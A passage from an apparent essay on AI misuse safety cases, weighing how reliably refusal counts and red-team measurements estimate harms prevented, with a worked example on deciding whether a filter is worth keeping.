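They argue that a developer can choose cautious values to make up for this. But the second assumption could lead the model to overstate the risk if safeguards deter people from trying, or to understate it if a capable assistant encourages people who would never have tried alone. Substitution is also partly hidden in the estimate of what people could do without the assistant. If a developer leaves competitors' models out of that estimate, its own assistant will look more dangerous than it is, and its safeguards more useful than they are.

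### Whether such numbers are worth having

These calculations look more exact than they are. In the safety case, the red-team times are measured, but experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time people are willing to spend. A figure of 1.0 successes a year could reassure a board or a regulator who would have questioned the guesses behind it. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Choosing cautious values throughout only partly solves the problem, because a developer that always assumes the worst will keep raising false alarms and restricting safe models.

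They reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Without a written model, people still guess at the steps in the chain, and others can't correct those guesses. For example, presenting 1,000 refusals as 1,000 harms prevented assumes 100% at every step, while saying that filters are pointless because everything is available online assumes that the share without a substitute is zero.

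The reply works only if the estimate is reported with its range and somebody uses both to make a decision. Suppose a company would keep its filter if it denied help in at least 40 cases per 1,000 refusals. The whole range, from 42 to 608, is above that threshold, so paying for a more precise estimate would be a waste. If the filter is so disruptive that it would need to deny help in 200 cases to be worthwhile, the best guess of 270 isn't enough to justify keeping it, because the range extends well below 200. The company should then test the substitutes before it decides.
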